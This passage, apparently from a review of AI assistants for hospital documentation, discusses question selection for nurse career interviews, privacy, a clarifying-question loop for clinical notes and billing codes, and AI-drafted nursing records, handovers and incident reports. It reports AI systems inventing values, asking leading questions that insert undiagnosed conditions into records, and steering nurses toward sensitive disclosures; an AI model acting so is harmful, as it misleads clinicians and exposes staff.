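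A language model writes several candidate questions as the conversation proceeds. Some deepen the current topic, while others approach the target, meaning an item of information that the system wants. The program converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and selects the candidate with the highest score:

score(*q*) = cos(*q*, *c*) + cos(*q*, *g*)

Here *q* is the candidate question, *c* the current topic and *g* the target. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A high-scoring question is therefore close both to what the person is talking about and to what the system is meant to find out.

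Nagasawa and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately and together.

| Condition | Candidate questions | How the program selects one |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deepen the topic | At random |
| B | Deepen the topic or approach a target | At random |
| C | Deepen the topic | By similarity |
| D | Deepen the topic or approach a target | By similarity |

They ran 100 simulated ten-exchange conversations in each condition. The program continued or switched topics at random, to imitate a person whose interest comes and goes. The 24 targets covered four levels of self-disclosure, which differ from Hashimoto's. Seven targets were about hobbies, four about past difficulties, six about minor weaknesses and seven about negative sides of the person's character.

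On average, the program collected 10.8% of the targets in condition A and 26.6% in condition D, or about 2.6 and 6.4 targets per conversation. Results varied less between conversations in condition D. The bias towards hobbies and past difficulties was strongest in the two conditions that selected questions by similarity.

The scoring formula helps to explain why. If the angle between the current topic and a target is *δ*, the highest score that any question can reach is

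2 cos(*δ*/2)

and the question that reaches it lies halfway between the two. With a single target, this works as intended. The first question covers half the distance, the next covers half of what remains, and the conversation approaches a sensitive subject gradually. With several targets, if the program compares them one at a time, the nearest tends to win. For example, a target 40° away allows a score of up to 1.88, but one 80° away allows only 1.53.

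The researchers think the vectors reflect how personal a text is more than its topic. If so, "How are your shifts?" may be closer to "What do you do at weekends?" than to "Do your shifts make you want to leave?" The simulated conversations opened with "What's been going on lately?", which is probably close to the questions about hobbies and far from those about character. Hobbies and past difficulties account for 11 targets, so the program can easily use up ten exchanges before it reaches the deeper targets. A real person's reluctance would make those even harder to collect.

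The researchers plan to take the level of disclosure into account when generating questions. One way would be to use Hashimoto's four levels to determine how deep the next question may go, then use similarity to compare only questions at that level. A hospital could also set a limit, such as no level 4 questions unless the nurse has agreed to them.

### What the nurse can keep from her manager

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that "there are no privacy concerns" because the manager never sees the conversation and the nurse can review and edit the report before sharing it.

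The researchers' safeguards are valuable. A nurse can talk a problem through with the assistant, see it in writing and then delete it, whereas in an ordinary interview she cannot take back a remark once her manager has heard it. The researchers also recognise that hackers could obtain the conversations or that someone could use them to train a model. To reduce these risks, they use employee numbers instead of names and recommend against storing logs, but these measures leave several privacy problems unsolved.

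Letting people edit their transcripts offers limited protection. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, a second could edit with help from a language model that highlighted identifying details, and a third could not edit. Free editing increased the number of identifying details by 2.6%, because some people added details to explain themselves more fully. Only 22.6% of the free-editing group removed more than they added. With the highlighting, the number fell by 41.2%, but the people who had disclosed the most removed a smaller share (36%) than those who had disclosed the least (62%).

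A nurse has a stronger motive to edit her answers carefully than a paid volunteer whose answers go to strangers. But removing names and places would do little to protect her, because her manager knows who she is. It would help more to highlight statements about leaving, health, family or colleagues, and to omit each one unless she chooses to include it.

The nurse especially needs this help if the assistant makes her more open. The 2014 experiment suggests that people relax when they believe nobody is watching, and this assistant speaks as Keiko Naasu, a kind senior nurse. A nurse who confides in Naasu may forget for a while that her manager will receive a report of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues recommend explaining why a bot is conducting the interview and how a person will follow it up. In a career interview, this explanation should come before the first question and include who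 will read the report.

Employee numbers make it harder for outsiders to identify a nurse, and Hashimoto and colleagues claim no more than that. The hospital that issued the number can still identify her, and her manager has to know whose report it is. Details of her career can also identify her. For example, the simulated nurse Aoi Endo is in her eighth year and is a deputy leader in internal medicine at a university hospital, a description that probably fits very few people there.

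The researchers' argument about logs holds only "if logs are not stored". The program sends the conversation to OpenAI several times in every turn, so the hospital would need assurances about OpenAI's copies as well as its own. The nurse cannot check either. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the "stranger" chatbot told people that it would not remember them, but the experimenters logged every message for technical reasons, although they did not inspect the content.

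Deleting the logs also creates a problem, because a reviewer needs the transcript to find hallucinated slots and values. The nurse could keep the only copy and show it if she disputes the report. Alternatively, someone outside her line of management could keep the transcript for a short, fixed period.

Some information about the nurse may never appear in the report. Hashimoto intends to test whether better question order improves the system's estimates of intention to leave. Such an estimate is a judgement about a nurse who may never have said she intends to leave. If the hospital stores the estimate separately from her report, she cannot change it by editing the report.

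The manager can also learn from what is missing. The managers chose the eight initial slots, so they know what the assistant was supposed to ask about. Suppose that 20 nurses in 100 are thinking of leaving, and that 15 of them delete the entry on career aspirations for next year. Suppose also that 5 of the other 80 delete it for unrelated reasons. With these invented figures:

share of nurses with a missing entry who are thinking of leaving = 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%

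Before seeing the report, the manager would have put the chance at 20%. She has learned nearly as much from the deletion as she would have from the entry.

A report that starts empty and includes only what the nurse chooses to add would reveal less. If 18 of the 20 and 60 of the other 80 leave the entry blank, the 20 account for 18 of the 78 blank entries, or about 23%. However, the manager would learn less from everyone, including nurses who would have been happy to tell her.

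All these protections are weaker if the nurse cannot refuse to take part. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest letting users stop a conversation that goes wrong, but do not discuss whether a nurse may decline to start one. Whatever employment law requires, a nurse may find it hard to refuse when her manager is waiting for the report.

Asking for consent on a screen may not be enough to ensure that a nurse agrees freely. Li and colleagues asked people who had been able to edit their transcripts whether they would also share the unedited versions. They could refuse without losing pay, but all of them agreed. They may not have minded, or they may have agreed out of habit. A nurse has more reason than they did to worry about how a refusal will look. The hospital could make refusal less conspicuous by letting any nurse write the report herself, under the same headings, so that the manager cannot tell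 who used the assistant.

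## When an assistant should ask a clinician to fill a gap

Physicians asked to clarify something about a patient usually have less reason to hold back than nurses in a career interview, but they may have forgotten the answer, never known it, or already given it. Each question also interrupts someone with other patients to see, so an assistant needs a way to decide which gaps are worth asking about. Cohen and colleagues, all at Amazon, tested such an assistant on 3,000 real US primary-care visits from 2025.

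Some hospitals already automate part of this work with hand-written rules. Tools such as AutoDx show physicians a ready-made prompt when the record meets certain conditions, and Cohen and colleagues cite research in which such tools cut documentation specialists' questions by 50% to 60%. A language model can also ask about gaps that no rule covers, but nobody will have checked the wording of its questions in advance.

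### Draft, ask, update

The assistant works in a loop:

1. The model reads the transcript of the visit and writes a draft.
2. It writes one question of at most 20 words about the most important gap, or it abstains, which ends the loop.
3. The clinician answers in at most five words.
4. The model rewrites the draft, with instructions to apply only the new information and preserve the rest.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the assistant reaches its limit of one, three or five questions. In the experiments, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, did everything, including playing the clinician. The researchers used the loop to produce clinical notes, lists of medical orders and lists of billing codes from the US version of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

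For notes, the question-writing prompt includes a rule that the career-interview system lacks: "Never assume a specific finding, drug, or value exists" unless the transcript or draft mentions it. The assistant may ask which medicines a patient takes, but not the dose of a drug that nobody has named. The prompt for orders has a similar rule, but the coding prompt does not. It forbids the model to mention the codes themselves and lists details to consider, such as severity, complications and whether a problem is on the left or the right. That list could easily lead the model to ask for a detail that the visit gave no reason to expect.

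The assistant often abstained from asking questions. Across the three budgets, it asked 9,088 of a possible 27,000 questions about the notes for the 3,000 visits, or about one per run of the loop. For billing codes, it asked 12,221, or about 1.4 per run.

### What the notes were missing

Before testing the loop, Cohen and colleagues compared draft notes with the final notes clinicians filed for the same visits. A language model read the transcript and assigned a cause to each missing fact.

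| Cause | Share of missing facts | Example | Where the fact could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the patient's record only | 32.9% | a dose or past illness | health record |
| Seen or felt, never spoken | 32.0% | an examination finding | clinician |
| Left out by the model | 14.9% | a fact stated in the visit | transcript |
| Implied | 11.2% | "same as last time" | clinician |
| Other | 5.6% | | |
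| Lay wording | 2.6% | "labs" for a named test | clinician |
| Transcription error | 0.8% | a garbled drug name or dose | clinician |

The four causes that point to the clinician add up to 46.6%, which the researchers report as roughly 47%. This is probably a little high, because the unspoken findings include vital signs, which a nurse may already have entered in the record, and a prescription could often correct a garbled drug name. No person checked the causes the model assigned, and Cohen and colleagues describe the percentages as a rough guide.

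Almost half of the missing facts were in the health record or the transcript, and a better assistant would look them up. A physician asked about an old dose would probably have to look it up too. In the experiments, however, the assistant could read only the transcript, so it could get facts from the record only by asking.

### What the two scores measure

Cohen and colleagues scored notes for completeness, or fact recall. A language model breaks the clinician's final note into small facts, then checks whether each one appears in the assistant's version:

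completeness = reference facts found in the draft ÷ all reference facts

If the clinician's note contains 20 facts and the draft has 10 of them, completeness is 50%. If the draft also wrongly states that the patient is allergic to aspirin, completeness is still 50%, because only facts in the note count. An invented statement can raise the score if it matches the note. Catching inventions requires checking whether each statement in the draft is supported by the transcript, the record or the clinician's answers. The researchers report no such check.

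The score for billing codes, F1, does count additions:

F1 = 2 × correct codes ÷ (2 × correct codes + extra codes + missed codes)

In one published example, a patient with high blood pressure had hurt his right knee in a fall. The reference has two codes, one for high blood pressure and one for a sprain of the medial collateral ligament, on the inner side of the knee. The first draft had the code for high blood pressure and a vaguer one for pain in the lower leg. With one correct code, one extra and one missed, F1 was 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1) = 50%. In its third question, the assistant asked which structure in the knee was injured. After the answer, the model replaced the pain code with the correct one, and F1 rose to 100%. If it had kept the pain code as well, F1 would have been 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%.

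The results for the real visits were:

| Questions allowed | Note completeness | Billing-code F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| No limit (model sees the reference) | 97.4 | 88.2 |

The gain for notes is much smaller than the audit suggested was possible. The drafts lacked about 53 points, and a clinician could have supplied 47% of those, or roughly 25 points, but the assistant recovered only 1.9. Five-word answers limit how much one question can add, but the rule for abstaining is probably a larger cause. Under that rule, the model must stop if the draft "already adequately covers the transcript". A draft can meet that condition and still lack every examination finding that the physician did not say aloud.

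The billing-code score improved much more, by 12.9 points. But the simulated clinician had the list of billed diagnoses, so part of this gain reflects how well short answers could pass on that list. F1 also treats the billed codes as correct, which they may not be.

Questions helped little when the input was already complete. Cohen and colleagues also used public transcripts of invented consultations, both intact and with part of the conversation removed. Asking up to five questions raised the F1 for medical orders from 51.7 to 65.9 on the incomplete transcripts, but lowered it slightly on the intact ones, from 70.5 to 69.1.

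### When a question makes the record worse

The researchers measured how the score changed after each of the 21,309 questions about real visits. On average, the score rose by 1.6 points for notes and 5.5 for codes. It fell after 1,834 questions (9%), of which 689 were about notes and 1,145 were about codes.

The 9% is a rough figure. It may include noise, since completeness reached only 97.4 even when the model had the reference, and rescoring an unchanged draft might also give a lower result. But it also leaves out a serious kind of harm. Completeness ignores additions, so a rewrite that added an invented drug to a note would count as harmful only if it also removed a correct fact.

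A language model then sorted the 1,834 cases by what was wrong with the question and, separately, by what was wrong with the answer. **Redundant questions**, which asked about something already settled, made up 39%. For example, a draft might include "Follow-up in two weeks to recheck blood pressure", and the assistant might ask, "Was a follow-up scheduled?" If the physician replies, "Yes, two weeks," and the model then writes "Follow-up in two weeks", the note loses the reason for the visit. The example is invented except for the assistant's question, which the researchers' scoring guide uses to illustrate the highest level of redundancy.

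Questions that asked for **unsupported detail** made up another 23% and were the only category of coding question that lowered the score on average. In the knee example, the codes were already correct after the third question. The assistant then asked whether the patient had slipped on ice, water or another surface, and the simulated clinician replied, "Not documented." It next asked whether the fall needed a code for its external cause. These questions didn't change the codes, but one unnecessary code would have cut F1 from 100% to 80%.

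The most common fault in the answers, at 40%, was that the answer added nothing and the model rewrote the draft anyway. In a published example based on a damaged public transcript, the assistant asked for the dose of Norvasc, a blood-pressure drug. The answer was "No information on this", yet the draft's completeness fell from 63.9% to 61.1% after the rewrite. These scores fit a reference note with 36 facts, of which the draft had 23 before the question and 22 after it, so the rewrite apparently lost a correct fact.

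In a further 32% of the harmful cases, the answer supplied a detail that was not in the reference, such as a dose, a subtype or the side of the body. The simulated clinician had been given the reference and told not to invent or speculate, but it did so in nearly 600 cases. Even a respondent that has the correct answers can invent a detail when asked for one.

### How a leading question gets an invention into the record

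An invented detail is harder to spot once a physician has agreed to it, because a physician's answer carries more authority than a model's guess. In a hypothetical case, Dr Ito sees a woman who has been tired for two months. The draft note records the tiredness and a haemoglobin of 10 g/dL. The assistant asks, "Is her anaemia from heavy periods or from chronic kidney disease?"

Nobody has diagnosed anaemia, and nobody mentioned periods or kidneys during the visit. The assistant introduced the diagnosis and both possible causes in its question to Dr Ito. Dr Ito, who is already with the next patient, replies, "Probably heavy periods." The assistant then updates the note to "anaemia due to heavy menstrual bleeding", dropping the word "probably". A reviewer who compares the note with Dr Ito's answer will find that they largely agree, so the reviewer has to check the question first.

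AHIMA and ACDIS deal with almost exactly this case in their guidelines on clarifying questions, which they call queries. Just as a question may not call a heart rate of 120 tachycardia, it may not call a haemoglobin of 10 g/dL anaemia. It should show where in the record each finding comes from, and it must not mention payment or quality scores, or use bold type or other emphasis to favour an answer. The guidelines describe three formats:

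- A multiple-choice question may introduce a new diagnosis if the record supports it. It needs at least one supported option and a way to give a different answer.
- A yes-or-no question is suitable only for a diagnosis or relationship that someone has already documented.
- An open question is always acceptable, although answers can be hard to interpret.

A better question to Dr Ito would be, "Haemoglobin was 10 g/dL (laboratory report, 3 March). What diagnosis, if any, does this represent?" She could then write "anaemia, cause unknown", or say that she can't tell yet.

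The standard also covers questions that software presents as "prompts" or "nudges". If nobody reviews these questions before they go out, the hospital should audit them regularly. Hendren (2026) reports in *Note from the ACDIS Director* that the associations finalised the text after nearly 200 individuals and groups commented on it.

Some of the assistant's published questions would probably fail this standard. The successful question about the knee offered "ligament, meniscus, muscle/tendon, or unspecified sprain", but cited no evidence and had no option for any other answer. The 20-word limit makes the standard harder to meet, because a question that cites two or three findings and offers several answers can easily run to 60 words. The guidelines allow software to put the evidence behind a link or in a menu, so the limit could apply to the question alone.

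A question can follow the rule and still influence the answer. In one of the guidelines' examples, a patient has severe lung disease and uses oxygen at home, and the options are "Chronic respiratory failure" and "Other explanation of clinical findings (please specify)". AHIMA and ACDIS do not consider this leading, because the record supports the diagnosis. But the second option requires typing rather than just a click, so a tired physician may well choose the first.

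The guidelines are not legally binding, but they have influence beyond the two associations. Livanta, a company that reviews claims for Medicare (the US public health insurance programme for older people), uses the previous edition to teach hospitals (Livanta, 2024). Canberra Health Services, in Australia, also requires non-leading questions.

A US legal case illustrates the risk when an organisation has money at stake in clinicians' answers. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care group, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations about Medicare payments, which are higher for sicker patients. The Department of Justice alleged in *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that, from 2009 to 2018, the group searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then sent physicians queries urging them to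 add these to the records of past visits, sometimes more than a year after the visit. It also alleged that the group linked bonuses to the results. The settlement did not determine liability.

The alleged scheme did not need a language model, but a model could send such questions much faster. For coding, Cohen and colleagues prompt the assistant to choose the question that would most improve agreement with the billed codes. If the hospital that billed those codes had pressed its physicians for diagnoses, a higher F1 would mean that the assistant had become better at reproducing the resulting codes.

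### When not to ask and when not to rewrite

Cohen and colleagues draw two rules from the harmful cases. The assistant should not edit the draft after an answer that adds nothing. It also should not ask again about facts already settled in the draft, or add detail to them.

A simple calculation shows why both rules are needed. Let *p* be the chance that the answer contains something new, *g* the value of that information, *r* the chance that a rewrite damages the draft, *d* the size of the damage, and *c* the cost of interrupting the clinician. If the assistant rewrites after every answer, the expected value of a question is

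*pg* − *rd* − *c*

If it rewrites only when it has learned something, the value is

*p*(*g* − *rd*) − *c*

The difference is (1 − *p*)*rd*, the damage from rewriting after empty answers. The rule against such rewrites prevents this damage without losing any information. For a redundant question, *p* is zero, so the value is −*c* even if the assistant does not change the draft, and only the rule against asking saves the clinician's time.

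With invented figures of *g* = 3, *r* = 0.1, *d* = 3 and *c* = 0.5, a question is worth asking when the chance of learning something new exceeds 27% if the assistant always rewrites, or 19% if it rewrites selectively. For ambiguous requests, *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) applies the similar principle of asking only when the answer would change the result.

Based on the published percentages, the two rules could prevent at most 57% of the harmful cases. Redundant questions were present in 39% of these cases and empty answers in 40%, with both in 22% (39 + 40 − 22 = 57). If the rules worked perfectly, about 790 harmful questions would remain, or 3.7% of the total. Refusing unsupported detail would remove some of those.

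Writing the rules into the prompt is unlikely to be enough. The prompt already included an instruction to abstain when no question would help, and the update step already included one to preserve unaffected content. Models also respond poorly to penalties for asking questions. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested models that could question a person before choosing an action. As the stated penalty per question rose from 1 to 10, asking stopped being worthwhile at about 5.3, but one model asked every time, whatever the penalty. When nobody invites questions, models commonly ask too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous, yet rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it.

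The program around the model can enforce the rule on rewriting. The simulated clinician had a standard reply, "No information on this", so the program could skip the update whenever that reply appeared. Real replies need more care, because "No known allergies" is an important medical fact that belongs in the note, while "I didn't ask about allergies" adds nothing and must not be recorded as "no allergies". Separate buttons for "none" and "not known" could let the clinician make this distinction.

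A hospital could also avoid most rewrites by having the program attach the question and answer to the note and leave the existing text alone. Under the AHIMA and ACDIS guidelines, a properly answered question that is part of the permanent record is enough to support a billing code, and the physician need not repeat the answer elsewhere. Attaching the question would also preserve its wording, so a reviewer could see whether it was leading.

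Redundancy is harder to detect. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a redundancy score and the clinician's confidence as low-effort filters, but both were weak predictors of the results. Confidence had the strongest correlation with the change in score, at 0.164, which explains less than 3% of the variation. The correlation for redundancy was −0.054, which explains about 0.3%.

Confidence may work even less well with people. The simulated clinician's confidence depended mainly on whether the answer was in the reference. In Chan and colleagues' robbery experiment, people who had answered a survey with misleading questions were more confident in their false memories than people who had not (0.84 against 0.48, *p* = 0.01), but no more confident in their true memories. Dr Ito could be sure of an answer that the question had suggested to her.

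Training can separate the decision to ask from the choice of question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a model that received one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking something useful. Without the timing reward, the model missed more ambiguous requests, and the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. One common failure was to write a question and then supply a plausible answer itself. In a clinical record, such an answer would be a hallucinated value that looks like a physician's statement, so the program should accept answers only from the clinician's input.

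Hospitals that audit an assistant could borrow the checks in *LHAW* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle incomplete instructions. It has separate flags for repeating a question, asking for information the agent already has, and asking three or more questions for little improvement.

### What a real clinician would change

Cohen and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what the questions can recover, because the simulated clinician could see the original transcript and the reference facts, was always available, and never lost patience. A real physician may misremember the facts or ignore the question. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, the models' success after asking depended almost entirely on how reliably the person answered.

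A real physician also has knowledge that the simulation lacked. Dr Ito may remember an examination finding that she never wrote down, and her answer would improve the record even though the finding is not in the reference. But a physician without the reference has nothing to check a leading question against. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the questions and scored the results, and no person checked its judgements. A model may rate its own questions as unusually clear and may match its own notes to a list of facts unusually easily. Scoring with a different model and having clinicians review a sample would show how much this affects the results.

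Cohen and colleagues did not measure the burden on staff. They limited answers to five words, but a short answer can take a long time to find. The simulated answers averaged nearly four words, so the limit may have cut off qualifications such as "probably".

AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2022 Update)* (2022) warned that unnecessary questions cause "query fatigue", and noted that an accurate code is not necessarily the most specific one. The current edition advises hospitals to monitor the number of questions and track how many go unanswered.

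Reading the updated draft takes time as well. *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing*, a review, finds that AI tools often reduce the work of writing notes but replace some of it with checking and correcting drafts. An assistant that rewrites the whole note after each answer could make the physician reread it each time.

The experiment averaged about one question per visit for the note and 1.4 for the billing codes. At those rates, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would spend 16 minutes a day on questions, assuming each takes 20 seconds, including the interruption. More than half of that time would go to billing codes, which also accounted for most of the measured improvement.

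The questions also differ in difficulty. Cohen and colleagues tested this by stopping the loop at the first question above a set difficulty. Notes kept almost all of their small gain with only yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact, such as a dose. Billing codes continued to improve with harder questions, such as which part of a knee cartilage was torn. A hospital could therefore limit an assistant to easy questions for notes, losing little of the gain, and leave the harder coding questions to documentation specialists, who can first check whether the record already contains the answer.

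## Fixed forms in nursing records, handovers and incident reports

Many hospital documents have the same headings for every patient, so an assistant that writes them does not need to create slots. Fixed headings prevent most hallucinated slots, but they can encourage hallucinated values, because the model may invent a value rather than leave a box empty. Hospitals and researchers in Taiwan, Singapore and Indonesia have built such assistants for nursing records, handovers and incident reports.

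### Dictated nursing records

*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets nurses at China Medical University Hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, dictate their notes into a mobile device at the bedside. Each note has four fields, known as DART: data (what the nurse observed), action (what the nurse did), response (how the patient reacted) and teaching (what the nurse explained). A speech recogniser turns the dictation, which mixes Mandarin with English medical terms, into text. GPT-4o then sorts the text into the four fields, and the nurse reviews the draft before uploading it to the hospital's records.

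Training Whisper, an existing speech recogniser, on recordings of nurses cut its error rate from 44.79% to 6.67%, counting characters in Chinese and words in English. The researchers then tested the whole system on 327 notes from routine care.

The main score for sorting is an average F1 of 0.82 across the four fields, ranging from 0.77 for action to 0.90 for data. The researchers scored each field only as "present" or "absent", so a draft gets full credit for a data field if both the draft and the nurses' reference version have something in it. A draft that records a dictated blood pressure of 120/80 as 210/80 gets the same score as a correct one.

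F1 was only 0.85 even with a human transcript, so most of the errors come from sorting the information into fields. The speech recogniser lowered the average F1 by 0.03, within the 0.05 the researchers had set as acceptable, but it lowered F1 in the action field by 0.06.

Leaving a field empty is often correct. The reference versions fill 540 of the 1,308 available fields, and only 123 of the 327 notes have a response. If a nurse dictates only that she gave paracetamol for a fever, the response field should stay empty. A model that writes "fever subsided" has invented a clinical outcome. F1 would count this as an error, but Su and colleagues do not report how many fields the model filled wrongly and how many it missed.

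A second call to GPT-4o checked the content separately by breaking each draft into small claims and comparing them with the human transcript. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in a note that lack support, averaged over all 327 notes.

| Source of the text | Average share of unsupported claims | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.6%) |
| Adapted speech recogniser | 2.51% | 26 (8.0%) |
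| Original speech recogniser | 8.98% | 65 (20%) |

The chance that a draft contains an invention is about one in 13 (26 of 327), not the published rate of 2.51%. In the 26 affected notes, nearly a third of the claims lacked support on average (2.51% × 327 ÷ 26 ≈ 32%). The notes average only 37 Chinese characters, four English words and three or four numbers, so a single invented claim can easily make up a third of a note.

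The model's notes contained about as many unsupported claims when it worked from human transcripts as when it worked from the adapted recogniser's output, so better speech recognition would not remove the remaining ones. Poor recognition adds many more, because the model then bases its note on words the nurse never said.

Su and colleagues do not break the unsupported claims down by type. Some may be harmless rewordings and others may be wrong doses. The check also does not cover omissions, and the same model wrote and judged the notes. The researchers acknowledge that nurses did not formally check the drafts' accuracy and recommend that future reviews look at doses and device settings.

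Counting everything absent from the transcript as invented may also be too strict. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a good clinical note interprets what people said, and that counting this way inflates hallucination rates. The argument is stronger for a physician's assessment than for a dictated nursing note, where the model only has to sort what the nurse said.

The number of notes nurses uploaded with the system roughly doubled from 32,724 in March 2025 to 65,417 in August, although they were free to type their notes instead. Su and colleagues did not measure errors during this period, but if 8% of the August drafts contained an unsupported claim, nurses would have had about 5,200 such drafts to catch that month. Of the 982 nurses in the participating units, 120 gave feedback; 91 were favourable and 29 were dissatisfied, mainly because of recognition errors and the continued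 need to check the drafts.

With more detailed forms, researchers can score individual entries. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that fills in flowsheets, the large tables in which nurses chart observations such as pulse or urine colour. A flowsheet can have thousands of rows, so the program first selects the rows closest in meaning to what the nurse has said, then has the model fill them in. On 149 dictations for three hospitals, F1 averaged 88.5% with GPT-4.1 and rose to 92.4% when the prompt included worked examples. *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Hwang and Kwak, 2026) reported an F1 of 79.6% on a test set from the same project's synthetic dictations.

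Corbeil and colleagues found that the models mainly had trouble choosing the right value on a medical scale and working out a medical identifier that the nurse had left out. Both tasks require an inference. For example, a nurse may say that a patient opens his eyes when she speaks to him, and the form may require a number on a coma scale, which would look just as tidy in the flowsheet if it were wrong.

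### An average temperature that nobody recorded

Much of what goes into a handover is already in the patient's record, so a program can collect it without asking the nurse. Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University connected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing software in October 2024. According to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the program fetches data from the laboratory, radiology and other systems when a nurse selects a patient. It sends each set to the model with a prompt to draft the matching section of the handover. The nurse then edits and confirms the draft.

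During development, the model was supposed to list the vital signs from the past eight hours in order, but it sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. Chen and colleagues do not report whether these averages were arithmetically correct. Even a correct average can hide a fever. For example, readings of 36.8, 38.9 and 37.1 °C average 37.6 °C.

The researchers first tightened the prompts, telling the model to reformat or summarise only the data provided and not to introduce new values or inferences. They also required a nurse to review, correct and confirm every handover. They considered the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs, and the software now displays the readings directly.

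Chen and colleagues were right to stop using the model for vital signs, because an ordinary program can copy readings into a table without inventing any. The same reasoning applies to blood glucose and laboratory results, which the published prompts also tell the model to extract, but they report withdrawing it only from vital signs. They found the model more reliable for summarising text such as radiology reports, although they did not formally measure its accuracy on any section.

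The recommendations section carries a different risk. It used to be left blank for the nurse to fill in, but the model now drafts advice on interventions, monitoring and prevention. This advice requires inference, which the general instructions forbid. Nurses cannot check it simply by comparing it with the record, as they can with a temperature.

Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues did not classify the edits, which could be corrections, additions or changes of style. At one hospital, the published number of edited drafts for each of the three shifts is the same in October and November, so one month's figures may be a copying error.

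Handovers took about 63 seconds less per patient than in the month before the change. It is unclear how much of the remaining time nurses spent checking. The published generation time is about 15% of the review time for every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that the researchers split the total in a fixed ratio instead of timing the two steps separately.

### Incident reports with visible gaps

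An incident report has to explain why something happened, and the reason may not be in any record. At Singapore General Hospital, nursing supervisors investigate incidents such as falls and medication errors. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps the supervisors write up their findings.

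The assistant prompts the supervisor to cover the elements of a World Health Organization (WHO) model for incident reports, including what happened, the likely causes, contributing factors, and what staff did in response. The supervisor answers aloud, and a language model arranges the account under the headings situation, background, assessment and recommendation. If a key element is missing, the draft shows a cue in its place. The supervisor must verify the draft and resolve every cue before transferring the report to the hospital's incident system.

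Teo and colleagues compared 75 reports written without the assistant between June and August 2025 to 75 written with it between January and March 2026. Two reviewers who had not worked on the project assessed each report without being told whether the supervisor had used the assistant. They scored completeness out of 18, giving up to two points for each of nine items, and rated the quality of the writing from 1 to 5.

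| Measure | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total completeness | 11.81 | 13.61 | 1.95 (0.91 to 3.00) |
| Description, per item | 1.86 | 1.94 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.16) |
| Explanation, per item | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.52) |
| Actions, per item | 1.27 | 1.43 | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32) |
| Writing quality | 3.61 | 4.13 | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.69) |

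The adjustment accounts for supervisors who wrote more than one report. The reports made with the assistant averaged fewer words (733 against 777), so extra length does not explain their higher scores.

The four headings could have revealed which reports came from the assistant, so the researchers turned 60 of the reports into plain paragraphs and had the same reviewers score them again. The difference in completeness was still 1.70 points, but the difference in writing quality fell to 0.25. Some of the apparent improvement in writing was therefore due to the layout.

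The before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Supervisors chose whether to use the assistant. Those who did wrote about 40% of the eligible reports and may already have been more careful writers. No supervisor contributed reports in both periods, so the researchers could not compare the same person's reports before and after. They also based both the prompts and the completeness checklist on the WHO model, and finalised the checklist after the prompts. The results apply to the whole process, since the design does not isolate the effect of the visible cues.

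The study also did not measure accuracy. The assistant keeps no audio recording or transcript, so the reviewers could not compare a report with what the supervisor had said. This matters most for the explanation items, which improved the most and are the easiest to fill with a guess. A tired supervisor who sees a cue for "contributing factors" might write "poor lighting" to clear it. The report would look more complete, but the hospital might replace the lights and leave the real cause unaddressed.

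The reviewers found explanations hard to score. In about a quarter of the reports, one reviewer gave the full two points for contributing factors and the other gave none, or one considered the item not applicable. Both scored explanations higher with the assistant, but the difference was significant for only one reviewer.

### A severity grade calculated by rule

*AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* (Putri, Rachmawaty and Jafar, 2026) describes an Indonesian system that restricts the model's role further. A nurse dictates or types an account of the incident. GPT-4o-mini tidies the text, suggests a category and assesses whether the sequence of events is complete. The program itself uses a fixed rule to calculate severity from impact and probability scores. The nurse confirms the model's suggestions, then a head nurse reviews the report and quality staff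 make the final check.

A fixed rule always produces the same grade from the same two scores. If the impact score is too low, the grade may be too low, but a reviewer can trace the error to that score. An error in a grade written by a language model would be harder to trace, and the same incident might receive a different grade if the model graded it again.

In the published evaluation, six experts judged the system's relevance and 17 prospective users judged its clarity, all with a 43-item questionnaire that the researchers had written. All six experts agreed on 40 of the items, and all 17 users agreed on 42. These scores support the researchers' plan to test usability next, but they are not evidence of accuracy, because nobody compared the model's categories with correct ones. A relevant and clear system can still put a medication error in the wrong category. Putri and colleagues state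 that they did not assess clinical performance.

### A valid format does not make a value true

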